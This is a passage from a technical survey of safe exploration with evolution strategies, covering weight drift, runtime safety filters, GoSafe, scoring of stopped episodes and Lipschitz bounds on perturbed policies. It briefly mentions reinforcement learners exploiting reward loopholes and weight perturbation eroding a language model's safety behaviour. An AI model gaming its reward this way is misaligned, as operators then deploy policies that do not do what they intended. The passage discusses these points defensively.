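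The parent can also fail while most of its offspring score well. The same work includes an artificial two-weight landscape shaped like a ring doughnut, where scores rise towards the centre but drop to zero in a small hole in the middle. With σ_w = 0.16, the ES placed the parent in the hole because most of its offspring then landed on the high ground around it. With σ_w = 0.04, it moved the parent far enough out for most of the distribution to miss the hole, and with σ_w = 0.002, the whole distribution sat at the hole's edge. In the first case, an operator who had watched only the offspring would have seen a successful training run and then deployed a policy that scored zero. Operators therefore need both a test of the parent and records of its offspring.

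*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) replies that the reported differences between evolution strategies and ordinary slope estimation fade when there are many weights. Its proof shows that subtracting the parent's score from each offspring's matters less as the population grows. But the proof uses the same perturbation size for both methods, while the claim about tolerance depends on large perturbations behaving differently from tiny ones. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the effect, and the humanoid network, which has 167,000 weights, is evidence that the effect can persist with many weights.

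Qiu and colleagues also report that their ES was less likely than reinforcement learning to exploit loopholes in the reward. They explain this with the same idea, arguing that a loophole is harder for a whole distribution of models to exploit than for a single model. This would be useful in a deployed parent, but it addresses the mismatch between the reward and what the operator wants, and doesn't limit what an individual offspring does.

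### Drift where the score is flat

Averaging leaves random changes in each update that are small compared with a perturbation but large compared with the useful part of the update. Dailey and colleagues estimate that, for a model with 7 billion weights and 30 offspring, the parent moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit towards a better score.

These sideways steps accumulate. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, show that where the score doesn't respond to the weights, the parent follows a random walk. After T generations, each weight has typically drifted by

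α·√(T/N).

They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, for 100 generations each. With their settings, the formula predicts a distance from the original weights of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00. GRPO moved the weights only about a hundredth as far.

In the Sudoku run, the formula gives a drift of about 0.002 per weight after 500 generations, which is twice σ_w. In every direction that doesn't affect the score, the final parent is therefore as far from the original as an offspring drawn with double the training noise. If a robot's training episodes never include an emergency, the weights that matter only for emergency braking can drift freely without changing the learning curve.

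Three studies from 2026 disagree on how much damage this does to language models. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies to train a small Qwen model on 200 Countdown examples. Its Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 generations, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning used to measure older abilities, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when they trained with GRPO instead. They also failed to reproduce the lead over GRPO that Qiu and colleagues had reported for evolution strategies. GRPO was ahead in seven of their eight comparisons.

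Hoy and colleagues found more mixed results. Over their four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, but on an instruction-following test ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The ES model lost much of what it had learned on earlier tasks when trained for 300 generations per task, but remained fairly stable with 100.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that drift need not cause forgetting. Their ES models drifted 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models and mostly kept their other abilities, so they attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on a small training set. Part of their evidence is how often at least one of 32 attempts at a question is correct. But a controller gets only one attempt at each action. On single attempts, their largest model did worse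 after ES on four of the five tasks it hadn't trained on, by about one point or less. The averages over 32 attempts don't show this loss.

All three groups observed drift, but they disagree mainly about when it does damage. Stopping when the score levels off is an easy precaution, because further generations add random movement without adding skill. A larger population also reduces drift but requires more trials. A third option is to reset the many small weight changes to zero after training and keep only the larger ones. When Ba and colleagues did this, the model retained most of its gains on the task. This is untested on a machine, and the trimmed policy would be a new policy that needs its own checks.

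A policy can also perform well overall and still behave unsafely. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that random changes to a language model's weights alone may weaken its safety behaviour and can expose failures that normal use doesn't reveal. During a long ES run, an operator should therefore retest the parent at intervals in rare situations where safety depends on its response, such as an emergency stop or a request it should refuse, and compare the results with those of the original policy.

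## Checking each action while a perturbed policy runs

The precautions so far come before an episode starts, when the operator chooses σ_w, compares actions on stored states or moves the offspring into a simulator. While an offspring runs on the machine, a safety filter can check each action it proposes and replace any that could lead to a violation. Unlike a bound calculated beforehand, the filter needs computation at every step, but the operator doesn't have to predict what the offspring will do.

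### What each check does

Hard limits are the simplest check. The software reduces any force above the motor's rating to that rating, and slows any change that is too fast for the gears. But in the earlier feedback loop x′ = 1.1x + u, an offspring that always sets u = 0 stays within every limit on u while x grows without bound.

To protect the state as well, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, predict one step ahead. They take a measured quantity c that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature, and fit a model to logged steps:

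c(next) ≈ c(now) + g·u.

A small neural network computes the sensitivity g from the current state. If the prediction exceeds C, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to C:

λ = max(0, (g·u + c − C)/(g·g)) and u_safe = u − λg.

The formula assumes that a suitable action exists and that at most one constraint is active at a time.

A control barrier function B(x) is positive inside a safe set of states and zero at its edge. The filter lets B shrink by no more than a fixed fraction per step, so the system slows down as it approaches the edge. In the feedback loop with a limit at x = 1, we could use B = 1 − x and let B fall by at most half per step. From x = 0.8, the next state can be at most 0.9, so the filter reduces any action above 0.02 to 0.02.

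Predictive filters plan further ahead. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses one on a simulated drone. The filter plans the next 20 actions, or 0.4 seconds of flight, and keeps the first one as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The plan must satisfy the constraints for every model error the operator considers possible, and it must end in a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the drone indefinitely. The filter applies the first action and then plans again. If it finds no better plan, the drone can safely follow the rest of the old one and then switch to the simple controller.

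García and Fernández check whether the current state is known. They store pairs of states and actions that imitate a safe but mediocre baseline policy, and count a state as known if it lies within a threshold distance of a stored one. In known states, the learner applies the stored action plus a little Gaussian noise. In unknown states, the baseline policy takes over. They set the threshold to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline.

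| Check | What the operator must know | What then holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | Ratings of the motors and gears | Actions stay within the ratings, but the state can go anywhere |
| Learned one-step correction | Logged steps, and how much slack to leave for inertia | The next reading stays below the limit if the linear model is accurate enough |
| Barrier function | A valid barrier function and a model of the system | The state stays in the safe set if the motors can deliver the required action |
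| Predictive filter | A model, a limit on its error and a safe final set | All constraints hold throughout, if a safe plan exists at the start |
| Known-state check | A baseline policy that is safe in the states it has demonstrated | No guarantee during exploration, but the baseline can often recover the system |

These checks also have to work together. If a rate limit slows a correction the filter has just made, the resulting action may no longer be safe. The filter's calculation should therefore include the motors' limits.

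### One filter step with numbers

Suppose the operator of the feedback loop forbids |x| > 1 and uses the one-step correction of Dalal and colleagues. Fitting the model to random pushes in both directions gives g = 1, so the filter predicts that the next state is x + u. This prediction omits the system's own growth of 0.1x because the model has no term for how the state changes when u = 0. The operator allows for this by setting the filter's limit C to 0.9, slightly below the real limit of 1.

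The offspring whose perturbation of 0.6 cancels the controller's gain outputs u = 0 at x = 0.95, which would move the state to 1.045, outside the limit. The filter computes λ = (0 + 0.95 − 0.9)/1 = 0.05 and changes the action to −0.05. The next state is then 1.045 − 0.05 = 0.995, which is inside the limit.

Action noise can produce the same proposal. At x = 0.95, the parent policy chooses −0.57, and a noise draw of +0.57 turns this into 0. The filter receives the same state and proposed action, so it makes the same correction.

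The slack of 0.1 is enough to keep the next state within the limits for any proposed action. After the correction, x + u is at most 0.9, and the growth that the filter ignores adds at most 0.1, so the next state can't exceed 1. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the lower limit.

The filter has to intervene more under weight perturbation than under action noise. Under action noise, the next proposal will probably be close to −0.6, which returns the state to about 0.5 without correction. The offspring keeps proposing 0, so the state creeps up to 1, where the filter acts as the controller and holds it there with a correction of −0.1 at every step.

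### Why a valid filter covers both kinds of noise

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. It concerns a set of states that contains no forbidden state and in which every state has an action that keeps the system in the set. If an episode starts in this set and the filter returns only such actions, the system is still in the set after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later one.

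The proof does not depend on how the policy chose its proposed action, so it covers "any sequence of task policies", including every offspring of an ES. The harm rate is therefore zero under both action noise and weight perturbation, for any σ_a, σ_w, horizon and population size, whether or not the policy has a memory.

A filter that plans several steps ahead may also need to estimate what the policy would propose next. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use such an estimate to limit corrections over several steps. With an ES, the estimate should use the weights of the offspring currently running. A wrong estimate leads to clumsier corrections, but the plan still has to satisfy the same safety constraints.

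Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs for each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. It had no violations in any run. The other used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It had some violations, though fewer than either of two learners without a filter. The first result matches the theorem's prediction, since a stationary car is known to be safe. The theorem didn't apply to the second filter because nobody had shown that the network's estimates were correct.

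### Where the guarantee stops

Model error does more harm with weight perturbation than with action noise. Suppose the feedback loop grows by 15% per step, but the operator allows for only 10%. The offspring that proposes 0 now settles at 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and stays in violation for the rest of the episode. Given enough time, every unstable offspring ends up there, and at σ_w = 0.2 about 1.2% of offspring are now unstable. With action noise of 0.2, the state rarely comes close to the limit, so the same error seldom does any harm. The choice of noise therefore affects safety when the filter is slightly wrong, though not when it is valid, because a bad offspring can stay for a long time in the states where the filter is wrong.

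Operators also can't always set the filter's error limit to the largest error they have measured. For their tests with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127 between their linear model and the drone's actual movement, but many of the largest values were outliers. They set the limit to 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but the safety proof no longer covers the rare larger errors. For an ES, the operator should also measure the error on flights by perturbed policies, because these may visit states that the parent avoids.

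The training data for a learned filter need similar care. Dalal and colleagues fitted their model to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Repeating one random action throughout each episode made the model's predictions more accurate than drawing a new action at every step, but the resulting filter worked less well. Low prediction error on logged data is therefore a poor test of a filter. A better test would be to run strongly perturbed policies through it in a simulator and count violations.

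With their filter, no violations occurred in ten runs of each of four simulated tasks, while many episodes ended in a violation when penalties in the reward were used instead. These counts come from evaluation episodes during training and exclude the random episodes used to fit the model, some of which could end in a violation. On a real machine, the data for fitting the model would have to come from existing logs or from trials under a trusted safeguard.

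A filter can also be left with no safe action. In the feedback loop, this happens beyond |x| = 10, where the actuator is too weak and the correction formula gives no usable action. Operators often soften the constraints, allowing the filter to violate them, with a penalty, when it finds no other solution. This keeps the filter running but gives up the strict guarantee.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a filter for this situation. The filter learns to predict the worst harm that will follow each action, and it is penalised both for predicted harm and for changing the proposed action. If no action is safe, the harm penalty dominates and the filter moves towards the least harmful action. After a light push, their simulated humanoid regains its balance and keeps clear of a person, but after a strong push it stops trying to balance and falls away from the person. In a walking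 task, the filter reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

This sensibly answers a question that older filters left open, but Zhang and colleagues say that their learned estimate is not a formal certificate. They train the filter on both recorded and random proposals, which should help it handle unfamiliar offspring. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise trains a filter to correct any outside controller, with a fixed penalty for each violation and a further penalty for changing the proposed action.

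### Methods that rely on small noise

The known-state check depends on the size of the noise. García and Fernández assume that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, so a slightly altered action leads to a state the baseline can still recover from. They call the standard deviation of the action noise the risk parameter and accept that exploration can't avoid all accidents.

In their simulated car-parking task, more exploration noise led to more collisions. The steering command ranges from −1 to 1. With σ_a = 0.0009, there were no collisions and almost no improvement on the baseline. With σ_a = 0.09, the total reward was highest, but the car collided in about 79 of 500 trials on average. With σ_a = 0.9, there were more collisions and less reward. In another test, they left out the exploration noise but raised the random disturbance in the steering from 0.1 to 0.3, and the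 car kept hitting the wall. A baseline's good record therefore applies only to the conditions in which it was tested.

An offspring in a known state can propose an action far from the stored one, and a single such action may take the system beyond recovery before the check detects a problem. The operator could limit the difference between the two actions to the size the method was designed for. Even then, the offspring's actions could differ from the stored ones in the same direction at every step, whereas fresh noise would partly cancel out. The failure counts for action noise therefore don't apply, and the operator would have to measure new ones.

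The same experiments included an evolutionary method that perturbs the weights of neural networks. It started from copies of safe policies but had no baseline policy to take over during an episode. In the parking task, it ended up performing about as well as the known-state method, but had more collisions along the way. In the helicopter task, it earned slightly more reward but crashed much more often. These results support having a fallback, but they are weak evidence for comparing the two types of noise, because only the action-noise learner had a fallback.

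### GoSafe: trying risky parameters with a backup ready

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) applies run-time monitoring to a search over controller parameters. Each trial uses one set of parameters, as in ES, but the algorithm chooses them with a statistical model of reward and safety instead of drawing them at random. The algorithm works in three stages.

1. Starting from the usual state, it tries only parameters that the model predicts to be safe. This is the earlier method SafeOpt, which can't cross an unsafe gap to reach better parameters on the other side.
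2. It tries safe parameters from other starting states. This builds a map of the states from which each controller can recover.
3. It tries parameters from anywhere in the allowed range and watches the state. If the state reaches the border of the map, a backup controller that is safe from that state takes over.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, the algorithm returns to the first stage and explores it. The algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no trial violates a constraint. This δ applies to the whole training run, so an operator can compare it directly with the acceptable risk for that run.

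The proof requires the operator to already have at least one safe set of parameters. The reward and the safety margin must also change smoothly with the parameters and the starting state, and the operator must know limits on how quickly they change. The measurement noise must be well behaved, and the monitor must measure the state continuously.

The hardware test used a Furuta pendulum, the same type of machine as in Hensel's experiments. Baumann and colleagues tuned two feedback gains while the controller received measurements only 50 times a second, compared with a typical 1,000 in robotics. They ran 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. Most trials in the third stage ended early because the backup took over, but the search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. They ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never dropped.

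A comparison method that discouraged likely violations but didn't forbid them found a similar controller much sooner. It took 28 trials in one run, dropping the pole 10 times, and 18 trials in another, dropping it 7 times. GoSafe used over a hundred more trials to avoid these failures, which is worthwhile if each one breaks the machine. The team set the model's confidence level by hand instead of calculating it from the theorem, so GoSafe's lack of failures is good experimental evidence but doesn't confirm a particular value of δ.

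The safety argument for the third stage doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses the risky parameters, so an ES could run its offspring under the same monitor once the first two stages have built the map. The handover must come early enough to allow for the fastest move towards danger that any offspring could cause between two measurements. Mapping combinations of parameters and starting states is practical for a few gains, but hardly practical for a network with thousands of weights. The operator could instead map only a simple backup controller and let the network's weights vary freely while the system stays inside that map.

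### What an ES learns when a filter is running

When a filter is used, an ES scores each offspring together with the filter. Suppose the score in the feedback example is the number of steps that x spends within its limits. With a valid filter, every offspring gets 500 out of 500, including the one that proposes 0 at every step, so the ES doesn't select for stable gains. The parent then drifts at random, as it does wherever the score is flat, and it can become unstable while its learning curve stays at 500.

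Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this dependence with PPO, which explores through its actions. During training, they filtered every action, reset the simulated drone to safe states and subtracted a penalty for each correction. They then tested the finished policies with and without the filter, on a task where the highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
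|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

Policies trained with a small penalty could hardly fly without the filter. A penalty weight of 10 removed this loss of performance with little downside. But every approach still violated constraints without the filter, whereas none did with it in place. A filter used in training should therefore stay in place afterwards, even if the policy's return doesn't seem to depend on it.

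The share of training steps that violated a constraint was 0.22% with a penalty weight of 1, compared with 83% in ordinary training and 67% with the best penalty for violations. The remaining violations came from softened constraints. Because each episode had 250 steps, a share of 0.22% is compatible with a harm rate per episode anywhere between 0.22% and 55%. In a second simulation, with random changes to the drone's dynamics and a simpler model in the filter, between 2.7% and 11.9% of training steps violated a constraint. The researchers flew only the finished policies on a real drone, so these figures don't show how safe it would be to train on one.

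An ES can use the same penalty by subtracting it from the episode's score:

F_i − κ · Σ_t ‖u_t − u_t,safe‖²,

where κ is the penalty weight. Offspring that need constant help then score worse than those that stay safe by themselves. The weight has to suit the spread of the scores. The offspring held at x = 1 needs a correction of 0.1 at each of 500 steps, so the squared corrections add up to only 5. If ordinary scores differ by hundreds, a κ of 1 will make almost no difference.

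*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises the size of the correction without squaring it. The same offspring then receives a total penalty of 50, while a single correction of 1 receives a penalty of 1 under either rule. The unsquared penalty therefore gives more weight to small corrections that last the whole episode, which are typical of a bad offspring. Logging the number of corrected steps alongside the penalty is useful because it lets the operator see whether the parent is becoming more dependent on the filter.

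### Scores from interrupted episodes

Stopping an episode early prevents further damage but can reverse the ranking of the offspring. If the score subtracts one point per step for energy, an offspring that completes 500 steps gets −500, while one that the monitor stops after 20 steps gets −20. The ES then moves the parent towards the stopped offspring. The operator can avoid this by giving a stopped episode the worst possible score for each missing step. This ranks good and bad offspring correctly, though the ranking may still depend on how readily the monitor stops an episode.

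Giving every stopped trial the same low score hides the differences between them. Baumann and colleagues score interrupted trials as 0 and successful ones above 0. If an ES did this and the monitor stopped 90 of 100 offspring, those 90 would be tied, and the update couldn't distinguish a near miss from an immediate failure. Scoring stopped trials by the time until the stop, or by the total correction up to that point, would separate them.

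This happens most at the start of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learner planned the path of a drifting car. Early on, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed so far that episodes ended prematurely. Later, the planner needed fewer corrections and the episodes became longer. In its first generations, an ES would mainly compare offspring by how long they lasted.

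A monitor may interrupt a trial that would not have failed, because it lacks data on that part of the state space. GoSafe can therefore return to interrupted parameters once its map covers more of the state space. An ES that stores random seeds can recreate an old offspring just as easily. García and Fernández learn only from episodes whose reward is within 5% of the best so far, but an ES can't simply copy this rule, because its update also uses the bad offspring.

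If a backup controller finishes the episode instead, its performance counts towards the offspring's score. A competent backup may do better than most offspring, and the ES would then favour perturbations that trigger it quickly. The score should include a penalty for each handover, large enough that handing over never raises the score.

Differences in starting state can also make one offspring look less safe than another. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random starting state, use the filter to check for a safe plan from it, and draw again if there is none. An ES can use one list of such states for the whole generation, so that every episode starts with a safe plan available and each offspring faces the same difficulty. On hardware, a person or the backup controller has to bring the machine to each starting state, and the filter should stay on during the move.

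## Bounding what a single perturbed policy can do

An operator who explores with action noise can clip every draw to a fixed size and calculate the furthest the noise could push the machine. A similar calculation for weight perturbations would let the operator approve or reject a perturbed policy before it runs. It has to convert the change in weights into a change in actions, then track the effect of that change through the episode.

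### From weights to actions to states

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much an output changes per unit change in an input. The calculation needs three of them:

- L_θ limits the change in the policy's action, in any one state, per unit of weight change.
- L_u limits the change in the next state per unit of change in the action.
- L describes the closed loop under the parent. If two states are a distance of 1 apart, they are at most L apart one step later.

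Let ‖ε‖ be the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In any given state, the offspring's action then differs from the parent's by at most

Δ = L_θ‖ε‖.

Now suppose the parent and the offspring start from the same state and meet the same outside disturbances, and let e_t be the distance between their states after t steps. In each step, the parent's control multiplies the existing distance by at most L, and the offspring's different action adds at most L_uΔ:

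e_(t+1) ≤ L·e_t + L_uΔ.

The distance starts at zero, so after T steps these additions sum to at most L_uΔ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)), or

e_T ≤ L_uΔ · (L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

The fraction at the end is the number by which the loop can multiply a change in action.

| Closed-loop constant L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
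| 1.1 | 16 | 1,160 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The multiplier never exceeds 1/(1 − L) when L is below 1, but it grows exponentially with episode length when L is above 1. With L_u = 1 and an action change of 0.01, the state error after 50 steps is at most about 0.1 for L = 0.9 and 11.6 for L = 1.1.

To use the result, the operator compares e_T with the parent's safety margin. If the parent always keeps the cart at least 30 cm from the end of the track, and the state error can't exceed 20 cm at any step, the offspring can't hit the end. This conclusion is certain, not just probable, if all the constants are correct.

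Action noise that the software clips to ±Δ obeys the same inequality, so a limit on per-step noise has a counterpart for weight changes, with the same worst case. Noise reaches that worst case only if it pushes in the most harmful direction at every step. If that direction stays the same and each push is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of 50 pushes in a row with the same sign is about one in 560 trillion. A perturbed bias pushes in the same direction at every step. In the earlier feedback loop, where L = 0.5, it eventually shifts the state by twice the change in action, which is exactly the limit in the table. The bound is therefore very pessimistic for action noise but can be realistic for a weight perturbation.

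Δ compares the two policies in the same state. In operation they soon reach different states, which also makes their actions differ. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) separates the two effects by writing an action's total sensitivity to the weights as its direct sensitivity plus its sensitivity to the state multiplied by how far the state has shifted.

In the feedback loop, the two effects can oppose each other. Starting from x = 1, a small positive ε changes the first action by ε but the third by about −0.35ε, because the weaker correction at the start leaves the system further from its target and the controller later has to correct more. To measure Δ, the operator therefore has to feed the same states to both the parent and the offspring, rather than compare their logged actions step by step.

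### Why the bound is often too large

A Gaussian perturbation of d weights has a typical length of σ_w√d. With σ_w = 0.01, this is 0.02 for the cart's four weights and about 2.8 for the 76,000-weight network considered for the robot neck. The effect on a single action usually grows much less than this length, because many small random changes partly cancel. For small perturbations, L_θ‖ε‖ is about √d times the typical change in an action, or 276 times for the neck. The bound must cover the case where every weight changes in the most harmful direction, which almost never happens in a random draw. Treating the draw as random gives tighter limits, but they hold only with a stated probability.

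L_θ is also hard to find for a deep network. The usual method bounds each layer's effect separately and multiplies the bounds, so their errors multiply too. If the bound for each of 16 layers is twice the layer's real effect, the product is 65,536 times too large.

Even a shallow network can have a large constant. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) calculates the constant for a network with one hidden layer as the largest of several terms, including the weight limit times the input limit and the square of the weight limit. With inputs up to 5 and a hidden unit whose steepest slope is 1, raising the weight limit from 1 to 10 raises the constant from 5 to 100. The guarantee can therefore get worse during training because the weights grow, even if the policy behaves as before. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and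 Joa (2025) say that the constants they need for neural policies are difficult to compute exactly, so they estimate them from trials.

The constants also hold only in a limited region. For a linear policy, the action change is ε·x, so L_θ is the length of the largest state in that region. A Δ calculated for |x| ≤ 1 doesn't apply at x = 2, where the action may change by twice as much. The calculation is valid only if the offspring, even with the resulting state error, stays inside the region assumed at the start.

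Measuring Δ on the states the parent visits doesn't avoid this problem. Researchers have studied it closely in imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's recorded actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the learner's error on the expert's states from its error along its own trajectory. The second error can be exponentially larger.

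*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learner without further access to the expert can't avoid this exponential growth if the system may be unstable. The growth can occur even when the system is stable, both by itself and under the expert's control. The paper also shows that simple copying avoids the growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough, which supports the earlier advice to include large displacements among the stored states.

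A stable loop can have an L above 1 because of how the operator measures distance. The earlier controller with a running total of past errors is stable, but if distance counts x and the total equally, a single step can stretch it by a factor of 1.45. Over 50 steps, the formula then gives a multiplier of about 280 million, even though changing the action by at most Δ per step can never move x by more than 3.45Δ. Measuring distance along the loop's two natural directions of motion instead gives L = 0.86 and a multiplier of about 7, times a fixed factor for converting back to the original distance. An operator who finds L > 1 should therefore try other measures of distance before concluding that the loop amplifies errors.

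### A system where the bound is accurate enough

For the feedback loop x′ = (0.5 + ε)x, the calculation takes one line. If |x| is at most R, the parent's control brings it to at most 0.5R, and the perturbation adds at most |ε|R. The next state is therefore also within R whenever

|ε| ≤ 0.5,

and the same argument applies at every later step. The offspring is actually stable for any ε between −1.5 and 0.5. The bound is exact on the side where the perturbation weakens the correction, but too strict on the side where it strengthens it.

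With σ_w = 0.2, this loss is easy to accept. The operator would discard about 1.2% of draws before running them, half of them runaways and half harmless, and every remaining offspring would keep the state within its starting range for an episode of any length.

The calculation can also allow for outside disturbances. Suppose the operator forbids |x| > 1, and gusts of wind can move x by up to 0.1 per step. The next state stays within the limit if 0.5 + |ε| + 0.1 ≤ 1, so the largest safe perturbation shrinks to 0.4. The operator then discards about 4.6% of draws.

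The bound works well here because the policy is linear with one weight and the parent's loop is comfortably stable. For a neural network, the operator can get a similar guarantee by limiting the action change directly. At every step, the software computes both the parent's and the offspring's actions and clips the difference between them to ±Δ. The limit then holds in every state, regardless of the number of weights, the depth of the network or the length of ε. The operator no longer needs L_θ and only has to analyse the parent's closed loop.

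With Δ = 0.2, the feedback loop keeps any offspring within 0.4 of the parent's path. For the offspring with ε = 0.6, which ran away without the clip, the state starts at 0.1 and grows as before until it reaches about 0.33. The clip then limits the action, and the state levels off at 0.4. The resulting score is for the clipped policy, and strongly perturbed offspring become harder to tell apart, but these drawbacks are modest compared with the benefit of a firm limit.

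The parent's loop is difficult to analyse if the parent is a neural network. Cao and colleagues use a structure that would help. They keep a simple, certified safe controller fixed and add the output of a network, which is zero when training starts. If the software also clipped the network's output to ±Δ, the operator would need to know L only for the fixed controller. The bound would then cover every parent and offspring in every generation, because each is compared with that same controller.

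### How far a linear controller's gains can move

Most linear systems have several states and motors, so a stability limit on the gains is harder to find than in the scalar example. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for such a limit. The system is x′ = Ax + Bu, where A describes how the state evolves by itself and B the effect of the actions. The controller is u = −Kx, where the matrix K contains the gains. The cost is the sum of squared states and actions over an endless run, weighted by the matrices Q and R.

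If K is stable, so is every K′ with

‖K′ − K‖ ≤ σ_min(Q)·μ / [4·C(K)·‖B‖·(‖A − BK‖ + 1)].

C(K) is the expected cost of the current controller. σ_min(Q) is the smallest penalty Q puts on any direction of the state, and μ measures how much the starting states vary in the direction where they vary least. Double bars around a matrix denote the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

The proof relies on the expected sum of squared states over an infinite run. This sum goes to infinity as a controller approaches the edge of stability. Inside the radius, the sum can rise only by a bounded amount, so no path of gains that stays within the radius can reach the edge.

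For the feedback loop, A = 1.1, B = 1 and K = 0.6. If Q, R and the average squared starting state are all 1, the cost is 1.81 and the formula gives a radius of about 0.09. This is less than a fifth of the true margin, since K can fall by 0.5 before the loop stops being stable. The operator can raise the radius to 0.125 by setting R close to zero. The formula remains valid because stability doesn't depend on how heavily actions are penalized.

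To keep perturbations of 2.5 standard deviations within a radius of 0.125, the operator would have to reduce σ_w from 0.2 to 0.05. By the earlier estimate, the ES might then need up to 16 times as many offspring for the same best improvement per generation. An engineer who knows A and B can calculate the stability of each perturbed controller exactly, with little computation. The radius is more useful when the engineer has only upper limits on the system's constants and a cost estimate from running the parent.

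The radius also shrinks when the parent is close to the edge of stability, which gives the operator a warning. At K = 0.2 the loop factor is 0.9, the cost with Q = R = 1 rises to about 5.5, and the radius falls to 0.024, compared with a true margin of 0.1. A σ_w that was small enough for the earlier controller may therefore be too large for this one.

Fazel and colleagues' learning algorithm perturbs the gains once per episode, as an ES does. It draws the perturbations from the surface of a sphere, so they all have the same length. With a Gaussian, some draws would make the system unstable and have infinite cost over an endless run, so the average cost wouldn't exist. An operator can also use a sphere, with a radius smaller than the stability radius, to keep every offspring stable.

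The new parent also needs a check, because averaging stable controllers doesn't always give a stable one. For a system with three states and three actions, Fazel and colleagues give two controllers that each bring the state to zero within three steps. The controller halfway between them is unstable, and under it the state can grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step. Testing the offspring one by one can't show that their weighted average is safe, but checking that the update is shorter than the radius can, because any such update leaves the controller stable.

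Fazel and colleagues also bound the change in cost within this radius, but the operator shouldn't use the bound as printed in the 2019 version, because its proof leaves out the cost of the state. As a result, the bound goes to zero as R, the weight on actions, goes to zero. With R = 0.0001 in the feedback loop, lowering K from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the cost by 0.23, but the bound is only 0.00012. The stability radius doesn't depend on this bound.

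### Limits on the change in score

A bound on the expected return, meaning the total reward with later rewards counting less, would cover nonlinear systems too. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, derive one in order to choose safe step sizes for updates. They also note that choosing parameter perturbations on real systems can be critical for safety. Let γ be the discount factor, by which each step's delay reduces a reward's value. Their results combine into

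|J(θ + ε) − J(θ)| ≤ L_R · L_θ · ‖ε‖ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P(1 + L_π))].

J is the expected return. L_R limits how quickly the reward changes with the state and action, L_P does the same for the next state, and L_π limits how quickly the policy's action changes with the state. The formula holds only if γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1.

This condition severely limits γ. In the feedback loop, L_P = 1.1 and L_π = 0.6, so L_P(1 + L_π) is 1.76, and γ has to be below about 0.57. At that discount, a reward five steps ahead counts for only 6% of its value. The actual loop factor is 0.5, because the controller's correction subtracts from the system's growth, but the formula adds the two as if feedback could only increase that growth.

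The bound is also loose where the condition holds. With γ = 0.5, a start at x = 1 and a reward of −|x| at each step, the bound on the change in return is 1.67 for ε = 0.1, but the actual change is 0.095.

In *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) argue that the condition is often unrealistic because it requires heavy discounting of the future, a system that draws all states together under the same actions, or a policy that hardly reacts to the state. They also show that the condition can't simply be dropped. In their example, the state grows by 15% per step until it reaches a limit. With γ = 0.9, the return has infinite slope at zero, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

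They prove a weaker bound for such cases: the return changes by at most a constant times d^α, where d is the distance between states and α is below 1. If α is 0.5, making the bound ten times smaller requires a distance a hundred times smaller.

Analysing the system and the policy together removes part of the difficulty. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) does this for the states that two policies visit. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its bound is

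distance between visited states ≤ γL_π′/(1 − γL_μ) × distance between policies,

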